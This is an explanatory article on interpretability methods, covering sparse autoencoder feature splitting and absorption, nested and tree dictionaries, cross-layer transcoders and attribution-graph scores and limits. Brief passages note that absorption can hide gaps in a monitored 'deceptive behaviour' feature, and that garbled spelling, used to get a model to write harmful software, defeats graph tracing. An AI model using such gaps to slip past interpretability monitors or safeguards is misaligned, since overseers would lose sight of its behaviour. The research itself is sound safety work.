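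Two findings supported the conjecture. Narrower features made narrower predictions, such as "dataset" and "classifier". And a second model, trained from a different random start, had similar features in its dictionary. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest match was 0.72. But both findings would also hold if the narrow features were combinations of broader ones. The effects of two directions add up, so "the" combined with "machine learning" would make "dataset" more likely too. And when two models are trained on the same text, the same combinations occur equally often for both.

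### Why the penalty favours combinations

In February 2024, Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the features were indeed combinations. Suppose a model represents "the" and "mathematical prose" separately. When a token involves both, a dictionary with a single feature for the pair needs one active feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

A small example shows when the combination is worth learning. Suppose that three concepts have directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when present, and that the dictionary has room for three features. The penalty weight λ is 0.5, so the best strength for each feature is 0.25 below its true value, as in the earlier two-neuron example. When two of the concepts occur together, using a separate feature for each gives a loss of 0.875. Their combined direction has length √2, or about 1.41, so a single feature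 along it has a best strength of about 1.16 and gives a loss of 0.645.

| What the token involves | Tokens | Loss per token, one feature for each concept | Loss per token, pair feature instead of the rare one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" alone | 100 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Mathematical prose alone | 100 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Both | 100 | 0.875 | 0.645 |
| A rare third concept | 20 | 0.438 | 1 |
| Total loss | | about 184 | about 172 |

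The second dictionary has no feature for the rare concept, yet its total loss is lower. With these settings, this is true whenever the pair is more than about 2.4 times as common as the rare concept. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises that threshold to about 16, but the frequencies of concepts in text differ by far more. Till also pointed out that a weaker penalty reduces the sparsity that makes features readable, and he doubted that any value of λ would avoid both problems.

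In this example, adding a fourth feature would recover the rare concept. Till argued that real concepts occur together in varying proportions, so an autoencoder can use its extra features for more mixtures of the common ones. Even in a dictionary large enough for everything, the single concepts would be hard to find among combinations with only slightly different meanings. On his reading, the feature for "the" in mathematics split into versions for topology and abstract algebra because the larger dictionary had room for rarer combinations, and the model itself might have no such features.

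Till proposed testing this by adding a penalty on features that point in similar directions. If the true features are nearly at right angles, the penalty should hardly affect reconstruction. A commenter reported trying it on a one-layer model with 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and the number of active features rose from about 17 to 18. This first result was promising, but the commenter did not report whether the combinations had disappeared.

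Another comment identified a problem with the conjecture's starting point. With unlimited features and data, an autoencoder can reconstruct everything perfectly with perfect sparsity, for instance by giving every activation its own feature. Its dictionary would then be a list of examples rather than a set of true features.

Two years later, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) supported Till's argument with proofs. The proofs assume that each concept is either present or absent and that the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other. If every feature in a dictionary matches exactly one concept, the average number of active features plus the average squared error equals the average number of concepts present. With three concepts per token and only two active features, the error can't fall below 1. A dictionary with features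 that combine concepts can do better, by an amount that depends on how often concepts occur together. Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the exact equation won't hold for them, but the incentive to combine concepts probably remains.

Mencattini and colleagues also derived conditions that any measure of mixed features should meet, and tested widely used measures against them on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly passed, and scores based on a language model's explanations did worse than much simpler measures. This matters for the 2023 results because Bricken and colleagues relied on human and automated ratings, and, as Till noted, a feature for a combination can have a sensible explanation.

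Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which researchers clearly learned little about the model from feature splitting. A dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations used 593 features for one direction along which the activations varied greatly, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. Perturbing that direction after the first token did not change the model's behavior.

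### Feature absorption

Till's combinations compete with rare concepts for space in the dictionary, but a combination takes no extra space when one of its concepts always implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary can have one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short" and "starts with S" together. Only the second feature is active on "short". Reconstruction is as good as with a separate feature for each concept, the dictionary is no larger, and the loss on "short" falls from 0.875 to 0.645, as in the table.

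*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this problem "feature absorption". The broad feature remains and looks easy to interpret, but it fails to fire on cases that a narrower feature covers instead, whereas ordinary splitting replaces the broad feature with several narrow ones.

The researchers first produced the effect with four artificial features and an autoencoder that could learn four. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the researchers made the second feature occur only with the first, the autoencoder's feature for the first fired only when the second was absent, and the direction it learned for the second was the sum of both features' directions. The other two features, which were still independent, were unaffected.

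They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features that Google DeepMind had released. The model had to name the first letter of a word after seeing a few examples, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, so every word had a known right answer. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction in the activations, to find out what information the activations contained. When they compared the probe with the autoencoders' features, no autoencoder matched it.

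In one autoencoder, a feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines how often a feature is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. The feature fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

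To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers switched off the "short" feature, which reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. When they removed the S direction from the "short" feature beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the information about the first letter had moved into a feature that would naturally be labeled "short".

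To measure absorption across many autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fired. They counted such a word as absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction overlapped with the probe's. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they had trained themselves on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem. Letter features in very sparse autoencoders were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in less sparse autoencoders caught more words but fired on the wrong words more often.

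These rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases in which several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has already moved information about the letter to another token position. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since thousands of words start with S and many have features of their own. Anthropic's July 2024 tests had found similar gaps in features for meaning, such as a brain science feature that did not fire on a passage about nerve fibres. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption partly explains such gaps.

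For safety work, absorption is more troubling than ordinary splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a split between one feature for words starting with a small "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L", and a researcher can use both. But with absorption, someone who monitors a feature for deceptive behaviour cannot tell which cases it misses, because its strongest examples all look right.

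If absorption lowers the loss, training an autoencoder more thoroughly won't remove it. In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) use "absorption" more broadly, for any feature that responds to two or more concepts. They prove that absorption in this sense arises when training gets stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one, and in their main example a second feature has died. Better training might fix that case, but it wouldn't close the gap at "short".

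### From true features to the wrong level of abstraction

Some of the evidence against the true-features conjecture came from Anthropic. In January 2024, three months after proposing the conjecture, Anthropic published a note on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The team had studied these networks before language models because it expected the small networks to be easier. They had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, and the team tried several dictionary learning algorithms on them.

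Many of the features corresponded to one way of drawing a digit, and a feature for a kind of zero also raised the network's score for zero. This match was the researchers' best evidence that the features were real. They had thought they might instead find features for parts of digits, such as lines and loops, but they found none. The error curve had no bend, so they saw no clear sign that the features were real and not just clusters of similar images.

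They added that the language model work had also found interpretable features, again without clear evidence that these were the true ones. Like the October paper, the note left open whether features are anything more than a useful abstraction.

By March 2025, Anthropic was describing splitting as a limitation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features imitate a model's MLP layers, and found many features that seemed to make the model produce a particular word. To test how general these features were, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true feature for saying "during" should be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. The features also appeared to become less general as the transcoder grew.

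The test was small, with twelve prompts and one word. The result also doesn't show that the features are wrong, since each might represent a real difference between contexts in which people write "during". The 2023 conjecture also predicts that larger dictionaries contain narrower features, but the team's view of them changed. The team saw narrower features as a step towards the true ones in 2023, whereas Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the level of abstraction they cared about was often not the level of their features. They also listed absorption as a limitation, giving the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

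A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation, so researchers can't get both general features and coverage by choosing the right size.

### Grouping features by hand

Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by merging related features into groups they called supernodes. They did this in attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. In one example, the model completes an invented acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, and all three features influence the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one.

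The researchers had no fixed rule for grouping features. Depending on the prompt and the claim they wanted to illustrate, they might group features that fired in similar contexts, promoted similar words or had similar connections in the graph. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

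Grouping features can also obscure what each one does. In a graph of how the model identifies basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers kept such features in a group if they shared something relevant to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that grouping features by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another. A second prompt may activate different features from the same family, so the mechanism can look different even if the model is doing the same thing. They did not discuss the further risk that, because researchers choose the groups after seeing the graph, a diagram can look simpler than the computation and another team might group the features differently.

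They concluded that the field probably needed a hierarchical method in which broad and narrow features could coexist, and they mentioned two candidates. The meta-SAE, an autoencoder trained on the feature directions of another autoencoder, can break a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The Matryoshka autoencoder instead changes how the features are learned.

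### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their method after Russian nesting dolls. One dictionary contains several smaller ones, each made up of the first part of the next. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

loss = error using the first *m*₁ features + error using the first *m*₂ features + … + error using all features

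For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 features. The smallest has to reconstruct every activation on its own, so it learns broad features. In the "short" example, suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in larger ones. If the S feature doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If the feature fires, the error is about 1. Absorption therefore adds about 1 to this error and saves only 0.23, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

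Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with a standard autoencoder of the same size, with 40 active features per token on average in both:

| Measure | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka version took about 50% longer to train. Its reconstructions were less accurate, but with more active features per token, the model's predictions were about as good as with a standard autoencoder. It was also better at isolating single concepts, and on almost all measures it improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary of 1,000 features had a feature for female words that did not activate on the name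 Lily. The Matryoshka dictionary had a female-names feature that did activate on Lily, as well as a separate feature for that name.

These results show that absorption depends at least partly on the training objective and is not an unavoidable result of learning more features. But *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that an autoencoder too narrow for the concepts in its data mixes correlated concepts into the features it has. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but makes this mixing worse, because its smaller dictionaries are in effect narrow autoencoders. In artificial data, absorption and mixing distort features in opposite directions and nearly cancel out when the smaller dictionaries are given a quarter of their usual weight. On language models, a weighting multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results on several tests than either a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder.

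*HiPACE* (2026) calculates another drawback of Matryoshka autoencoders. Suppose that *k* specific concepts under one broad concept occur together, that each adds a detail with squared length α², and that each active feature adds a penalty of λ. A standard autoencoder drops the details once λ exceeds α²*k*/(*k* − 1), but a Matryoshka autoencoder drops them once λ exceeds α². With two details at a time, the Matryoshka threshold is half the standard one. The argument assumes that the first feature has already learned the broad concept, which training doesn't guarantee. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also doesn't ensure that two runs find the same features.

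A Matryoshka dictionary also doesn't record which narrow features belong to which broad one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by looking for pairs where the narrow feature almost never fires without the broad one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can mislead. A feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" was active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, but only weakly and for no evident reason.

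Their own autoencoder assigns each narrow feature to a parent during training and lets it fire only when the parent does. On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 features, it did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders on splitting and absorption, but it reconstructed activations better and found many more parent-child pairs with related meanings. Another hierarchical design, based on the matching pursuit algorithm, reconstructed activations best but did worse than a standard autoencoder on splitting and absorption.

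The tree had many more dead features than the other designs, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure. Each feature can have only one parent, but Bricken and colleagues had found features that merged as well as split. For example, a feature for "the" in physics writing could reasonably belong under both "the" and physics, but the tree can place it under only one.

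## Prompts on which attribution graphs explain little

Even a dictionary in which no feature split or absorbed another would only list the concepts active on a prompt. It wouldn't show how the model gets from one concept to the next and then to an answer. Attribution graphs trace those steps, but Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts on which the graphs are close to useless. Most of these failures result from choices the researchers made so that they could draw a graph at all.

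### The cross-layer transcoder

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations, so its features describe what the layer represents but not what it computes. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

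If *x*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*, the strengths of that layer's features are

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

where *E*ₗ is a matrix of learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer *l* adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ

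Here *D*₁ₗ holds the weights with which the features of layer 1 write to layer *l*, and so on. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted and true outputs, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty on each feature:

penalty = λ tanh(*c* × length of the feature's output weights × its strength)

The researchers choose λ and *c*. The tanh function rises steadily at first and then levels off at 1, so making a strong feature stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. Tanh therefore pushes feature strengths down much less than the L1 penalty, which had made them too low. Templeton and colleagues had found that a tanh penalty made their autoencoder's features less interpretable, but Ameisen and colleagues found that tanh and JumpReLU together gave a slightly better balance of error and sparsity than the alternatives.

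Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. For Haiku, the figures were 21.7% and 235.

Cross-layer transcoders make attribution graphs shorter because their features can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes.

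The replacement model is the original model with all its MLP layers replaced by the transcoder's features. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. Small errors build up in the replacement model because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

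### From a transcoder to a graph

A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't reliably explain any particular answer, so for each prompt they study, the researchers build a corrected version called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and how the model rescales the residual stream, and treat both as constants. They then add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token position. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

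Holding attention and rescaling constant makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The edge between them equals the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, which measures how far the first feature's output, carried along the residual stream and through attention heads, points in the direction that the second feature reads. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so they fully account for its strength on that prompt. For example, if a feature with strength 2 has a weight of 1.5, its edge to the second feature is 3. If the second feature also receives edges of 1 and −0.5, its value before the threshold is 3.5.

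The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens, and the error nodes. An error node stands for the correction at one layer and one token position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method does not explain what produced the error.

Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They first measure each node's influence on the output. They drop the minus signs from all edges and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

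*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. They keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence on the output, and then the edges that carry 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers called these thresholds arbitrary, but others have adopted them, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Finally, they group related features into supernodes by hand.

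### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths free of error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

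A toy graph with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has one token, two features, two error nodes and one output:

| Edge into | Edge from | Size | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | Token "Dallas" | 4 | 0.80 |
| "Texas" feature | Error node 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "Say Austin" feature | "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.75 |
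| "Say Austin" feature | Error node 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Output "Austin" | "Say Austin" feature | 6 | 0.60 |
| Output "Austin" | "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.30 |
| Output "Austin" | Error node 2 | 1 | 0.10 |

The "say Austin" feature has an influence of 0.60 on the output. The "Texas" feature has an influence of 0.30 directly and 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 through "say Austin", for a total of 0.75. The token "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", so its influence is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. By the same method, error node 1 has an influence of 0.15 and error node 2 has 0.25. The influences of the token and the two error nodes add up to 1, and the replacement score is the token's share, 0.60.

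For completeness, the shares of input that don't come from errors are 0.90 for the output, 0.75 for "say Austin" and 0.80 for "Texas". With a weight of 1 for the output itself, the score is

(1 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.80) ÷ (1 + 0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.83

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts each step separately, while the replacement score counts a path only if none of its steps comes from an error node. If every node received 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness would be 0.80 for paths of any length. The replacement score would be 0.64 for paths of two steps and 0.41 for paths of four.

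The research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the graph of this prompt made with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Path length could explain most of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives about 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives about 0.40, which are close to the reported replacement scores.

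Those scores are for graphs before pruning. After pruning, every removed node counts as an error. On a prompt with an invented acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A looser threshold left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while a stricter one left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. The researchers deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams that appear in the papers, because those diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

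In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model and kept using a transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06, so completeness alone would barely have shown that the transcoder no longer fitted the model.

The replacement and completeness scores don't measure whether people can understand the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made from all of a model's own neurons has no error nodes and a replacement score of 1.0. More active features can also raise the replacement score without improving reconstruction. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and scored each on the same 100 prompts. The one with the worst reconstruction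 had the second-best replacement score, 0.589. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others. Their own design did best, with 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness.

Published scores are also hard to compare for other reasons. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95, but on much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same names for scores that count only the features a user has grouped.

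### About a quarter of the prompts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and adds that this share was difficult to quantify precisely.

The statement is useful because it reports the experience of the people who knew the method best. Someone applying the same tools to a new prompt of the same kind should have expected to fail more often than not. The statement is also unusually frank for a paper built around case studies, and it appears near the beginning, before any of the successes.

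The researchers themselves decided what counted as satisfying, and they did not publish a list of the prompts, the number they tried or a rule for telling success from failure, so the share is not a measurement. They may have picked prompts that they expected to suit the method, which would make the share too high for ordinary text, or hard ones because these were more interesting, which would make it too low. The companion paper's more systematic test used 260 passages of ordinary text, but it measured the two scores and not whether anyone learned something from the graphs.

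Lindsey and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if they learned something interesting from its graph. A quarter of the prompts met this standard, but that doesn't mean the graphs explain a quarter of what the model does. Even in the successful cases, they wrote, the mechanisms they described were only a small fraction of those at work.

The researchers report a similar figure for their study of poetry, in which they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In one poem, the first line ends in "grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", which is good evidence of planning in that poem.

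The researchers gave two possible reasons. The transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or the model may not always plan. A graph without planned-word features is consistent with both, so the "about half" figure doesn't show how often the model plans or how often the method misses a plan. A missing feature seems less likely for a common rhyming word than for a London borough, but that is only a guess.

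### What the failed graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the limits of attribution graphs with example prompts, several of them very simple. One reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which shows little more than that the model wrote the name because it was in the prompt.

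The graph leaves out the interesting step, which is how the model found the right word to copy. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones to determine where to read, then copies information from there. The researchers treat attention as a constant, so the graph shows the copying but not the comparison. In small models, induction heads look for a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt". Earlier methods could explain this in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the new graphs might count as "a kind of regression".

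Neither score would reveal this failure, because both count only the influence that comes from error nodes, and the missing explanation is not in an error node. A graph can therefore score well without explaining anything useful about the answer.

The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question that asks what year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The model answers "B". Its graph traces this to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Investigating by hand, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these affected the answer. They proposed a possible mechanism but stressed that much of it was conjecture. They suspected that attention was the central step on a wide variety of prompts.

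Attention can also leave smaller gaps in successful graphs. When the research model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

Error nodes caused a different failure. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for harmful software in deliberately garbled spelling, and the model refused. The graph contains features related to refusal, but almost every node on the garbled words is an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was very unlike the transcoder's training text. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways, so this weakness matters a great deal for safety.

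Errors may also be concentrated in a model's middle layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers the same number of active features, the transcoder left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, compared with 5 to 12% in the first few layers and under 4% in the last. Lindsey and colleagues found that the middle of a graph typically contains the more abstract concepts, while the ends contain features for particular words. If Claude resembles Qwen in this respect, the transcoder is least accurate at the steps researchers most want to see.

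A graph also omits every inactive feature. An edge's value is the source feature's strength multiplied by a weight, so a feature with a strength of zero has no edges leading out. But the model may give an answer because something switched a feature off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher has to find out what turned the "can't answer" features off, but the graph leaves those features out by default.

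Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and examining features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works when researchers already suspect what the model might have done instead, but it partly gives up the main attraction of attribution graphs, which is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis. The paper suggests switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active, but leaves this to future work.

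In their own limitations section, Lindsey and colleagues list the conditions under which the method tends to fail:

- Copying words from earlier in the prompt is a large part of the task.
- The prompt is unusual or concerns something obscure, so the transcoder has no suitable features.
- The researcher wants to know why the model did not do something.
- No single output token contains the crux of the answer.
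- The prompt is long.
- The model has to go through many internal steps.

The first three conditions match the failures above. The fourth arises because a graph traces one output token, and a paragraph may have no single token worth tracing. Long prompts produce larger graphs, and each additional step can introduce more error, just as the replacement score falls when paths get longer. These conditions cover much of what people ask chatbots to do, since real conversations are often long and the answers run to several sentences.

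### Tracing attention

On 31 July 2025, four months after introducing attribution graphs, Anthropic published a fix for the first of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a head attends to a position and which heads carry each edge.

The first part uses the fact that a head's attention score is a simple product. If *q* is the residual stream at the position doing the reading and *k* is the residual stream at an earlier position, the score is *q*ᵀ*Wk*, where *W* is a matrix belonging to that head. The researchers write *q* and *k* as sums of sparse autoencoder features, plus a constant offset and a reconstruction error, and multiply out. Each pair of features then makes its own contribution:

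contribution = strength of the feature at *q* × strength of the feature at *k* × (*d*ᵀ*We*)

where *d* and *e* are the two features' directions. Together with the terms for offsets and errors, the contributions add up exactly to the score. There can be many of them, since 100 active features at each position make 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them and look at the largest.

The second part was harder to combine with the existing graphs. An edge between features several layers apart can include many routes, each through a different combination of heads. In a model with ten heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can pass through any of the ten heads or stay in the residual stream at each layer, which gives 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring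 layers. Each route along an edge then passes through at most one head, so they can calculate how much each head contributes.

The researchers' graphs no longer use cross-layer transcoders, so effects that pass through MLP layers are not linear. The researchers warn that the resulting edges may be impossible to interpret or may hold only for the exact prompt. They had tried two designs with features for the attention layers, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

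On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method fills in most of what was missing. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to the title before the name, "Aunt", and copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers tested this by changing only what the second group of heads read at "Sally". When they removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

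The researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10% of the heads to get this effect. When they held the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, so they suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to "Sally". They also left out the effect of word order, although the model would need to pick the right aunt in a text that mentions several.

The multiple-choice question confirmed part of the earlier conjecture. The heads that carry the answer attend to features for correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C could change the model's answer. But the researchers could only partly explain the earlier step, in which the model determines that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error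 nodes hide the connections between the two positions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but the method gave no clear evidence of this. One set of attention heads responds when the colour fits the fruit, and another responds when it doesn't. Changing the output of a single such head could reverse the answer. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. An ordinary attribution graph could not have shown the role of these heads, because the same kinds of feature on "banana" feed into both answers and the difference is largely in which heads carry them.

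Kamath and colleagues describe their method as simple and "somewhat brute force", and they acknowledge that its explanations are incomplete. A head divides its attention among all positions, so each position's share depends on the scores of the others. If "Sally" scores 5 and the only other position scores 2, "Sally" gets about 95% of the attention. If a third position also scores 5, that share falls to about 49%, although the explanation of the score for "Sally" stays the same. The method does calculate scores for every position, including the contributions that lower them, but a researcher has to search by hand for the ones that matter.

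The repair does little for the garbled request, where the problem was missing features. It also doesn't add inactive features to the graph, although it can show one feature reducing attention to another. The paper again presents selected examples and gives no new estimate to compare with "about a quarter", so readers can't tell how many more prompts the graphs can now explain.

Work on attention has continued in 2026, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, has added graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that use features for attention layers and trace why heads attend where they do. In May, Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text. The tool addresses a weakness of the 2025 case studies, which named each head after its role on one prompt even though the researchers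 expected most heads to have other roles on other text.

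## Whether an attribution graph shows the model's own mechanism

A graph can have readable features and few error nodes and still describe steps that the model never takes. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which sort the same list by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement model's steps match the original's. They test it by changing something inside both models and comparing the effects.

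### Agreement on the given prompt

The local replacement model used for each attribution graph adds the transcoder's reconstruction errors back as constants, so it produces the same output as the original model on the prompt the graph was made for, however poor the transcoder is.

Suppose a layer turns an input *x* into *x*², but its transcoder has learned 2*x*. On a prompt where *x* is 3, the layer gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the method adds a constant 3 to make them agree. If *x* rises to 4, the layer gives 16 but the corrected transcoder gives only 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. But a Taylor approximation normally also matches the function's slope at that point, whereas the transcoder's slope is 2 and the layer's is 6. A smaller error wouldn't necessarily correct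 the slope. A transcoder that had learned 3*x* would need no correction on this prompt, but its slope would be 3 instead of 6.

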